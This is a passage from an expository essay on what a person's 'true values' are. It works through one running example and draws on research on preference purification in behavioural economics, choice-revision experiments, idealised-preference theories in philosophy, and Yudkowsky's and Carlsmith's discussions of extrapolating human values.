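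### Values in the way a person divides up the options

A search for reward signals might miss some values. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz 2024) describes Masha, a woman who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat with dairy, and neither her feelings nor her choices suggest otherwise. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still thinks of the Sabbath as separate from the rest of the week. Aronowitz argues that Masha is ambivalent and still holds some of her old values, because they survive in the way she divides up her options.

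The argument relies on comparing people with artificial agents in a hedge maze. An agent that trims the hedges has to represent their height, while one that only finds the exit needs just a floor plan. Someone who knew which distinctions each agent drew could guess its goal. But a designer chose those distinctions to suit the goal, so they only reflect that goal. People get their distinctions from many other sources, including language, custom and their own past. For example, French speakers watching a film are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving figure changes direction. Because people's distinctions carry information about what matters to them that their current rewards don't, Aronowitz concludes that the distinctions are part of valuing.

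Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he considers only whether they have one pane or two, although he knows a visible coating protects birds much better. If he regularly overlooks such things, Aronowitz would say that he only half cares about birds, whereas the usual view is that he cares fully but reasons badly.

Hamza's case is more convincing than Masha's, because people do judge how much someone cares by what they notice. Masha's question may just be a habit, like reaching for the old light switch after moving house. Aronowitz knows of no experiments on whether old values persist in this way. Researchers could ask people who have left a religion to plan meals using a different set of categories. If they felt that something was missing, that would favour Aronowitz's reading, and if they switched without noticing,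 it would suggest a habit.

If Aronowitz is right, preference claims leave out something important about how people would categorize the options themselves, because the person asking usually supplies the categories. Mara's canteen divides its food into meat and vegetarian dishes, so her lunches don't show whether she would have divided it that way herself.

### Minds without hidden depths

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, denies that the mind has any such hidden source. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he discusses Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. Readers can argue about what she really wanted, but there is no truth about it beyond the text, because Tolstoy invented her. Chater thinks a real Anna who survived would be in much the same position. If someone asked her why she had jumped, she would invent a plausible answer, as a reader might, rather than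 find one stored inside her. Much of what the brain does is unconscious, but in Chater's view none of it consists of hidden beliefs and desires.

Chater draws on choice blindness and on vision. People looking at a page feel they see all of it clearly. In experiments that track readers' eyes, a computer replaces the letters outside a small window around the point of gaze with rows of x's, and they hardly notice. The whole page seems to be in view because a glance supplies any detail as soon as the reader wants it. Chater thinks preferences seem to exist already for the same reason, since the mind produces one whenever somebody asks.

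The comparison can be turned against Chater, because a glance can supply any word only if the word is on the page, and a believer in true values thinks that Mara's answers come from something equally definite. Critics can also point to how slowly stated values change over twelve years, and to Simonson's inherent preferences, such as a liking for a firm pillow. Chater explains consistency by saying that people base new thoughts on earlier ones, much as judges follow precedent. This can account for a good deal, but a store of precedents that shapes what Mara says, and that she can't inspect, is a hidden source of a kind. If the precedents were consistent enough, they might even pass Wentworth and Lorell's test.

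Hayden and Niv cite Chater for the narrower point that when two options meet a person's needs about equally well, the brain may pick at random, use a rule of thumb or repeat an old choice. This is easier to accept than the claim that there are no hidden desires, since thirst seems to be there before anyone asks about it.

Asking people questions they have never considered could help show how far Chater is right. If Mara's answers come from settled values, they should be consistent from the start, however a researcher words the questions. If she improvises, the wording should strongly affect her first answer, and her later answers should follow the first as a precedent. The students whose social security digits influenced the prices they would pay, but hardly affected their rankings, may have had a settled ranking of the goods and made up the prices on the spot.

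## True values as preferences cleared of mistakes

Economists who advise governments need a way to identify true preferences now, without waiting for neuroscientists to find a value signal in the brain. Many of them start from what people choose, remove whatever they count as mistakes, and treat what remains as people's true preferences. Hausman calls this "preference purification". If it worked, Mara's true values would be the ones she would act on if nothing interfered with her reasoning, and we could check her claim about vegetarian lunches against them.

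### Better off as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised this approach in *Nudge* (2008), a book about improving people's decisions by changing how options are presented. One of their main examples is a cafeteria much like Mara's. Customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently, and the director has to put something there. She can't simply give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should choose the arrangement that makes customers better off, "as judged by themselves".

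Customers' choices change with the display, so the director can't simply treat them as the customers' own judgement. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. So she has to work out what each customer would choose under those conditions. That choice must also be the same wherever the food stands, or she can't use it to decide how to arrange the display. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume the choice would stay the same without defending that assumption.

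In some cases the assumption is harmless. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy suppliers who sell the same product under complicated tariffs, so that many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely call this a mistake, because the cheapest tariff is the best one whatever a customer's preferences. We can't rank a coffee mug and a sum of money in the same way. In one experiment, students who had just received a mug typically valued it at $7.12, while students offered a choice between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation was mistaken.

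### Choices that agree across settings

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method. They separate the options from conditions that affect the choice but that a policy adviser considers irrelevant, such as the order of dishes on a counter. One option ranks above another only if someone chooses it over the other under all those conditions. If the choice varies with the conditions, the adviser has to accept that there is no ranking.

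Mara usually took whichever dish came first, so if we treat her more frequent choice under each order as her preference, we get opposite preferences for the two orders and the method gives no ranking. Looking at each lunch separately doesn't help, because she took each dish at least once under each order.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest getting more rankings by discarding "suspect" choices, which are those made when something impaired the person's attention, understanding or ability to carry out a decision. Mara's purified preference then depends on which days' choices we discard.

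| Days discarded as suspect | Lunches left | Purified preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 vegetarian, 4 meat | None, because the orders disagree |
| Meat first | 4 vegetarian, 1 meat | Vegetarian |
| Vegetarian dish first | 2 vegetarian, 3 meat | Meat |

Either decision could be right. Mara may have been so hungry when meat came first that she took the nearest plate. Or she may have wanted meat all along and, when the vegetarian dish came first, been too distracted to look further along the counter. Evidence about her attention, such as a recording of where she looked, could justify discarding particular days, but her choices alone can't, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

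Mara's claim that she prefers vegetarian food may be a sensible reason to discard the days when meat came first. But the purified preference would then depend on her claim, so it couldn't serve as an independent check on it.

### The rational agent inside

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but inattention and weak will distort how the person acts on them. Infante and colleagues don't think economists believe this literally. They object that the method works only if people are like this, and that nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Behavioural economics began with evidence that people don't reason like the agents in economics textbooks, so it is odd for behavioural economists to assume that everyone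 has such an agent inside them.

They illustrate the problem with a customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who shares all of Joe's feelings but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle whether health or enjoyment matters more. If they don't, he will still feel drawn to the more prominent food, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Removing all of Joe's mistakes could therefore leave his choices as dependent on the display as before.

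This seems right, at least for close choices. It doesn't show that every choice that varies with the setting is free of mistakes, and Infante and colleagues don't say it does.

Their other main example is the statistician Leonard Savage, who caught himself breaking his own theory of rational choice. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4, and Savage chose 1 and 4. He later rewrote the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

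| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either gamble, so Savage reasoned that only the first eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4. Anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should therefore prefer 3 to 4. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, and found that he wouldn't. He switched to gamble 3 and said that he had corrected an error.

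But he could also have become consistent by keeping his preference for gamble 4 and giving up the one for gamble 1, since his theory implied that the two preferences conflicted but not which one to change. Infante and colleagues observe that he chose between them by asking himself a third question and trusting that answer more than the other two. They see nothing wrong with doing so, but they also see no reason to think it led him to the only correct answer.

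Some economists use statistics to try to remove mistakes from preferences. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. They suggest estimating how far the answers overweight losses and distort probabilities, then calculating what the patient would choose without these effects. Infante and colleagues doubt that the effects are errors, because a patient who gives extra weight to an outcome with a stated 1% chance still believes that the chance is 1%.

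The doctor still has to choose something, and a consistent model of the patient may be the best available guide. Infante and colleagues accept this use of the method, which they call "regularisation". They compare it to an economist assigning one address to a person with two homes in order to map unemployment. The address makes the map possible, but it isn't a hidden fact about where the person really lives. Similarly, a canteen manager could record Mara as vegetarian when ordering food without claiming to have found her true preference.

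### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

Hausman agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and that he would prefer fruit if he made no mistake. This inference relies only on ordinary facts about Joe, and Joe can dispute the conclusion.

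Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered by adding to the story. Their Joe cares about health but also about small pleasures, and he thinks life has room for both discipline and spontaneity. At the counter, hungry and looking at the cake, he decides this is a time for spontaneity. Later, in front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman's conclusion holds only if Joe reasons correctly at the mirror and not at the counter, and Infante and colleagues see no basis for that except the assumption that Joe has a hidden capacity to weigh everything properly.

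We could ask Joe which setting best represents his true self. One objection is that his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask. Hausman suggests eliciting preferences in an unbiased setting, but this has a similar problem. Lichtenstein and Slovic got different rankings of bets from two ways of asking, neither of which is obviously biased.

Mara's case supports Hausman's view better than this version of Joe's does, because her regrets are consistent. If they stayed consistent at the counter, at home and among friends who eat meat, we could reasonably say that she prefers vegetarian lunches and sometimes fails to act on that preference. She could have that preference without an inner agent producing it. But the argument would depend on her regrets and her claims agreeing across many settings, and many people's preferences may not pass that test.

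*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* counts a choice as expressing a person's values if the choice fits a plan based on a commitment that is stable and that the person feels. If Joe has such a plan for his diet, his preference at the mirror has more authority than his preference at the counter because of the plan, not because he reasons better at the mirror. The paper accepts that this test doesn't apply to every choice. It wouldn't apply if Joe had no plan and decided each day whether to be disciplined.

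### Purification as tidying up

A later version of purification makes no claim about how people reason. It defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary counterpart whose attitudes all fit together and who otherwise differs from the person as little as possible. Philosophers call this kind of fit structural rationality. It concerns only how attitudes relate to each other, not how anyone came to have them, so Mara could have purified preferences without an inner agent to produce them.

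The philosopher John Broome formulated one requirement of structural rationality that concerns means and ends. If a person intends an end, believes that it requires a certain means, and believes that taking the means is up to them, then they must intend the means. Suppose Mara intends to avoid supporting meat farms and knows that this requires taking the vegetarian dish, but on Tuesday she intends to take the meat. Changing her intention for Tuesday would make her attitudes fit together.

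But so would giving up her intention to avoid supporting meat farms. Each is a single change, so it isn't obvious which imaginary Mara is closer to the real one. The general intention may be tied to more of her other attitudes, including her regrets, in which case dropping it would be the larger change. But there will sometimes be ties. One proposal is to break them with general knowledge of what is good for people, which would favour the Joe who eats fruit, since health usually is. This is less useful for Mara, because knowing what is good for her doesn't tell us how much she cares about animals.

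This version avoids the objection that purification invents an implausible psychology, but the person may not actually have the purified preferences. That may not matter to an economist who wants evidence about Mara's welfare, since what a more consistent Mara would want could still be a good guide to what would benefit the real one. It matters more to someone looking for the true values behind her claims, because this version identifies those values with the preferences of a hypothetical Mara.

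### Whether any general method could work

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* asks whether there could be a general rule for getting from inconsistent choices to true preferences. It identifies four conditions that economists have used to define welfare. Roughly, they are:

- **Normative individualism:** the person's own judgement is the standard for their welfare.
- **Behavioural context-independence:** their choices don't change with the setting.
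- **Normative context-independence:** their true preferences don't change with the setting.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** their choices show what they truly prefer.

Mara's choices seem to change with the setting, so the second condition fails. If her true preferences stay the same, some of her choices don't reflect them, and consumer sovereignty fails too. If all her choices reflect her true preferences, those preferences change with the order of the dishes. Purification assumes that her true preferences stay the same. But the main reason to expect people's true preferences to be the same in every setting was that their choices were the same, and that reason no longer holds once their choices vary. The paper concludes that a general method of purification might be impossible.

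The result is less final than the word "impossibility" in the paper's subtitle suggests. It shows that a purifier has to assume that true preferences don't vary with the setting, and that inconsistent choices don't support this assumption. It doesn't show that true preferences do vary, or rule out purification where there is independent evidence of a mistake, as with the energy tariffs. In the later *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that economists should say openly which values they rely on when they define welfare. They warn that defining it in advance may violate normative individualism, and propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, "consumer autonomy", that leaves room for people's errors.

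Others have considered dropping the idea of a single exact ranking. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) explores what would follow for welfare economics if true preferences sometimes depend on context. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that economists model people as having precise attitudes when their real attitudes are often fuzzy. Mara's concern for animals, if it is fuzzy, may favour vegetarian lunches in general without settling what she should have on Tuesday. In that case, a method that always gives an answer would attribute to her a preference she doesn't have.

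### Letting people correct themselves

A person may be able to say which of their own choices were mistakes, even if nobody else can. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this with 110 participants, most of them students, and six standard rules of rational choice. One rule was that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them, with real money at stake, or to make the choice themselves. They chose the rule about 85% of the time. They chose the reversed version of each rule, such as one that picks C over A in the same example, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them.

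The participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule they had wanted and their lottery choices, and let them change either, both or neither.

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
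| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they usually decided that the choices had been wrong. This is good evidence that many violations of these rules are mistakes by the person's own standards. People left a third of the conflicts alone, and these are harder to interpret. Some people may have been tired, since they seem to have left more conflicts alone as the session went on. Others may have accepted the inconsistency.

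An online version with 500 people, which tested only one of the rules, had less encouraging results. Under this rule, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. More people chose this rule than its reverse, by 75% to 25%. But when people's choices conflicted with the rule they had chosen, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether it was the sensible rule or the reversed one. Nielsen and Rehbeck think that online participants paid less attention, but the result still suggests that some people revise their choices only to follow a rule they have accepted.

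People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the sensible rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people changed their choices because they had seen an error, we would expect careful thinkers to change theirs more often. But this is only a correlation, and the careful thinkers may have had better reasons for their original choices.

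Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a longer procedure. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, presenting the same investments in seven ways. One screen, for instance, showed a gamble in two stages, while another showed only the overall chance of each outcome. They then showed students pairs of their choices that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could change one choice, both or neither. As a check, the researchers also asked about pairs that already agreed. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

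The returning students revised 46% of conflicting pairs to agree, but changed only 1.9% of pairs that already agreed. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, the share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. One kind of conflict, in which students chose differently depending on whether they had just turned down a safe investment, was about as frequent at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). These students may care about what they have given up, in which case treating the difference as a mistake would remove part of what they value.

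### Finding a preference or making one

People revise towards consistency in these experiments, but they could be recovering a preference they already had or forming a new one. Benjamin and colleagues looked for evidence by comparing the two sessions. If students were uncovering settled preferences, their revised choices should agree across sessions more than their first choices did. Agreement rose from 68.1% to 72.2%, and from 72.5% to 77.7% for students who saw the same sums of money both times. This is some evidence that the students were moving towards something stable, but the increase is small compared with the fall in conflicts within each session. Much of the new consistency seems to have come from students making their choices fit each other within a session.

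Conflicts also became more common again between the sessions, though not as common as at first. This is weak evidence either way about whether students had found definite preferences. We might expect a student who had found one to keep it for a few weeks, but investing is unfamiliar, and people can forget how to read a diagram without forgetting what they want.

The students' own explanations are more informative. When asked why they had changed a choice, they picked "I made a mistake when I first chose" 45.7% of the time, but they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" 38.4% of the time. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better. That is possible, but the answer more naturally means that the questions changed what they wanted. People aren't always right about why they changed their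 minds, so neither answer is decisive.

One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants wrote that the lotteries where they had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had changed all of those choices to match the rule. This person seems to have used the rule to settle hard choices, much as Savage used his third question. That is a sensible way to decide, but it isn't evidence that they already preferred what the rule picked.

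The way researchers ask may also matter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tested whether violations are mistakes, and that both of the main approaches involve some kind of "education" or "preaching". Showing people a rule or pointing out a conflict could itself influence what they prefer. Researchers could test this by presenting the same conflict to different people in different ways and seeing which choice they keep. If their choices depended on the presentation, the revised preferences would need purifying too.

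Both probably happen. Someone who misread a chart and then corrects the choice has recovered a preference, while someone who was torn between two investments and picks one to be consistent has made a new one. If we showed Mara the record of her ten lunches, she would probably agree that the order of the dishes shouldn't matter and say that she prefers the vegetarian one. That answer would be another preference claim, though a more considered one than her first and a better basis for planning her lunches.

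## True values as what a person would want with full information and reflection

Showing Mara a record of her ten lunches would give her a little information and a reason to think. Some philosophers and economists go much further and define a person's true values as idealised preferences, meaning what the person would want if they knew everything relevant and had reflected on it properly. Mara's idealised preferences can include wants she has never had, such as a liking for a dish she has never tried, unlike her purified preferences, which are what remains of her choices once the mistakes are removed.

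### Manifest preferences, cognitive psychotherapy and the adviser

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished "manifest" from "true" preferences in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. A person's manifest preferences are the ones seen in what they do, and these can depend on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for them, so saying that someone wants something bad for them can only mean that it conflicts with what they want at a deeper level.

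In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi treated both what people say and what they choose as evidence of their actual preferences. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. If he knew the medical facts, he would want medicine A. Ron's request is still a useful first estimate, which the facts can then correct, because it shows that he wants to get well.

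Addiction is harder, because an addict may know all the facts and still be torn between the pleasure of the drug and the damage it does. Harsanyi thinks we can learn what is really in the addict's interest only from the addict's own considered judgement, and he takes a request for medical help as a sign that the addict is serious. Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, a preference his doctors could not have learned from pharmacology. Harsanyi admits that nobody can observe informed preferences directly, and in hard cases he seems to estimate them from what people say after careful thought.

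Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a fashionable taste that someone has feigned for so long that they no longer know what they like. Excluding such a taste is sensible, but more information wouldn't necessarily get rid of it, so Harsanyi needs a separate idea of which preferences are really the person's own.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure for reaching idealised wants, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could make a difference. Nobody may use praise, blame or rewards to influence the result. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process. Suppose Mara says she can't stand mushrooms, and her dislike comes from one spoiled meal she ate when she was six. If the dislike would fade after she had thought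 about its origin often enough, her claim accurately describes her present feelings but is a poor estimate of her idealised preference.

Allan Gibbard objected that thinking vividly about facts can also destroy sensible wants. Someone who kept picturing other people's insides might stop wanting to eat with others, but that would hardly show that the want had been irrational.

Peter Railton's account avoids this by separating the person who has the information from the person who lives with the result. He imagines a version of someone who is fully and vividly informed and makes no errors of reasoning, and asks what this adviser would want the actual person to want. In one of his examples, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, but his adviser does, and would want him to have clear fluids instead. The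 adviser may want things for the actual person that the adviser wouldn't want in their own situation. A fully informed Mara would have no use for food labels, but she would probably want the actual Mara to read them.

Mara says she prefers vegetarian lunches, and her adviser would naturally start there. If the adviser knew that Mara was anaemic, she might want Mara to eat differently, but only because Mara already cares about her health.

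### Whether anyone could be the adviser

On these accounts, the person must know both the facts about each option and what it would be like to live through it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked for a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual". Such a forecast is easy to imagine for a choice of lunch, but several philosophers have argued that nobody could have one for a choice between whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable.

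Sobel's best-known example is a first kiss. To compare all of Mara's possible first kisses, an adviser has to know what each would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone. After trying one, the adviser can no longer experience the others that way. Even if we wiped her memory before each kiss and restored all the memories at the end, she would be judging each kiss as someone who remembers hundreds, and it isn't clear that her opinion would be of much use to Mara, who will have only one first kiss.

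Connie Rosati makes a related argument about character, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. One person can try both liquorice and peach ice cream and compare them, because choosing between them doesn't change who she is. But becoming someone who notices and shares other people's feelings, or someone who stubbornly ignores them, develops some sensibilities and stifles others. To appreciate both lives from the inside, the adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

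Rosati also doubts that people would care what their advisers wanted. Suppose a woman constantly tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and will probably want her to stop. But the woman herself may lack empathy and be unmoved by what her adviser wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

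Norlin answers that Rosati has shown the adviser to be very hard to imagine but not impossible, and that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything. If the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. This is a reasonable concession. It makes little difference in Mara's case, since she could learn nearly everything that matters about lentils, but it weakens the account more when someone is deciding whether to have children or leave a religion. People make some of their most important value claims about choices like these, and the limited adviser may understand the alternatives no better than they do.

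### Learning the same things in a different order

Even an adviser who could hold all the information would have to acquire it in some order, and the order might matter. Suppose Mara's concern for animals starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. She takes a source seriously only if its conclusion is within 40 points of her own view, and then she moves halfway towards it. A documentary about slaughterhouses argues for 90, and a farmer's memoir argues for 10. She ends at 70 if she watches the documentary first and at 30 if she reads the memoir first, because the first source moves her too far from the second to take it seriously.

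If Mara watches the documentary first, she moves to 70. The memoir is now 60 points away, so she dismisses it and stays at 70. If she reads the memoir first, she moves to 30, dismisses the documentary and stays there. She has seen the same two sources either way, but her informed preference is for vegetarian lunches in the first case and quite possibly for roast chicken in the second.

A defender of idealisation could say that dismissing a source because it is far from one's own view is bad reasoning, which an ideal Mara would avoid. That may be right about facts. But people also use their existing values to decide which films, friends and arguments to trust, and it is hard to see how they could form values otherwise. Accidents can also have lasting effects. In the Swedish choice blindness experiment, some of the altered answers persisted for a week, though this doesn't show that the effect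 would survive more thought.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in which it is unclear what full information should include. An altruist learns that a certain novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. The altruist regards the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it would regard it as a better vision of life. If full information includes the novel, the altruist's true values are egoistic. Leaving the novel out would require a justification.

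### Why idealise at all

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a different problem, aimed at the view that Mara's attitudes make things good for her rather than merely indicate what is good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes his comparison with a watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if Mara's wants determine what is good for her, it is hard to see why anyone should improve them first.

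The obvious reason to appeal to idealised wants is that they give more plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks that changing a theory to produce the expected results is ad hoc unless there is some other reason for the change. Another reason is that people do seek information when they are unsure what is good for them. Enoch thinks they do so because they implicitly believe in facts about value that are independent of their wants. He exempts from his criticism philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that this exempts many of the best-known defenders of idealisation, including Brandt and Railton, who offered their accounts as revisions of this kind.

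Sobel's main reply is that information improves a want in a way that has nothing to do with independent facts about value. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clean the person's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first taste. They don't need any idea of which flavour ought to win. The facts they need to get right are about what each flavour is like.

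A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. Sobel thinks that, in a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have. An informed want is more truly a want for its object, so people who ground value in wants have a reason within their own view to prefer informed wants to uninformed ones.

Enoch also assumes that such people should start with actual wants, because what is good for a person shouldn't be alien to them. Sobel denies that informed wants are alien. Parents say "try it, you might like it", and travellers ask locals which restaurants are good. Sensible people don't refuse such advice because the resulting wants would belong to someone else. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

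Sobel seems right about the cases he describes. If Mara says she prefers the vegetable soup but doesn't know that it contains beef stock, then in an obvious sense she doesn't want *that* soup. But her error is about the soup, not about herself, so correcting it doesn't require assuming that she has hidden values she failed to report. Someone who shares Turchin's doubts about true values could therefore accept Sobel's reply.

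The reply also justifies less than many idealisers want. It supports giving Mara an accurate picture of her options, but not obviously making her calmer, kinder or more consistent. Even with that picture, she may remain as torn as SuperReasoner was between cake and fruit.

### The extrapolated wishes of humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a collective version in 2004. He wanted a goal that a very powerful machine could safely pursue, given that people disagree about values and have often been wrong about them. Under his "coherent extrapolated volition", the machine would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed.

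Yudkowsky's simplest example resembles Harsanyi's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B. The helper starts from Fred's request and corrects it using what Fred wants and what is true. Yudkowsky recognised that predictions of what a person would want become less reliable as they move further from what the person says. He used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable, "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

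Extrapolated wishes may not be decent. Harsanyi accepted that a person's true preferences might include sadism or envy, and excluded such preferences from his account of what is good for society. To deal with such wishes, Yudkowsky relies on agreement between people and on their wishes about what sort of people to be. A sadist who wishes he weren't one would lose the desire. If he is content with himself, he might keep it, but everyone else could outvote or block him.

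An early critic pointed out that a person's mood when they first heard an argument could affect which arguments they came to trust, so small accidents might lead the extrapolation to very different results. Yudkowsky answered that the machine should act only where people's wishes cohere. Later critics replied that people's wishes may cohere very little.

In one rather heated exchange, a critic doubted that human preferences are coherent, and a defender of the idea invited him to hand over all the money in his bank account. The critic answered that he wanted to keep his money, but that this was a want he had now, and it guided him whether or not some idealised version of him would endorse it. His wish to keep the money shows that he has at least some preferences steady enough to act on, but not that extrapolating them would lead to one set of values.

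Another defender imagined a thousand copies of one thoughtful researcher living together comfortably and deciding, by a large majority, what a machine should do. He accepted that slightly different versions of this arrangement might reach very different decisions, and would be content with one drawn at random. This is a fair defence of the procedure as a way to avoid disaster, but it requires giving up the claim that the procedure finds out what people truly value, because two draws could disagree without either being mistaken.

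### Whether choosing a procedure is choosing values

Carlsmith's best guess had been that something like idealisation makes things valuable, but he came to think that it can't provide the authoritative standard people hope for. He compares humans with a robot whose designers have written "maximise paperclips" in a slot in its program. We could make this robot cleverer and better informed, then check that its goal hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot, and if a person's values are whatever the idealising procedure produces, we can't test a procedure by asking whether it preserved them.

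Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate machines made of mirrors. It says the machines compute something a little like happiness, though not conscious, and that this is the best explanation it can give a human. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He doesn't know whether to regard the being as himself with better judgement or as an alien who used to be him.

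One might choose the procedure without consulting anyone's attitudes, by requiring only full information. Carlsmith finds this the most appealing option, because someone with full information has learned everything the world could teach them. But they would still have to settle conflicts between their wants, and facts alone weren't enough to settle them before. If we also require empathy, calm or a particular way of balancing principles against intuitions, we favour some values over others. For example, being calm rather than passionate may help someone decide about a mortgage, but it isn't obviously better for deciding whether they love somebody.

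The person's own attitudes could determine the procedure instead. Mara might say that she trusts herself most after a good night's sleep and a talk with her sister. But she may be torn about procedures as well as lunches, and she may be wrong about which procedure to trust. It is also unclear why her views about procedures should override her other values. If a procedure she endorses implied that she should stop caring about animals, she could reasonably doubt the procedure.

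Defining the right procedure as the one an ideal Mara would choose is circular, because identifying the ideal Mara already requires the right procedure. It is like telling a divided committee to pick a voting system by using the best voting system. Requiring Mara to approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

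Carlsmith considers the hope that most reasonable procedures for idealising a person would lead to roughly the same place. He thinks they might, and that even if they didn't, they could still agree on a lot. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to devote his life to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Where the versions disagree, he thinks he has to choose which to listen to, and that this choice creates a standard rather than discovering one, much as a commitment does on Ruth Chang's view. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend would be free to reject that self.

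So choosing a procedure is at least partly choosing values. How much this matters depends on how much the results of reasonable procedures differ, which nobody has measured. Any of them would work for Ron's medicine, but the answer for Mara's lunches may depend on whether the procedure gives more weight to vivid pictures of animals or to the pleasures of eating with friends, the two things she was trying to compare.

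### What Americans say about changing their minds

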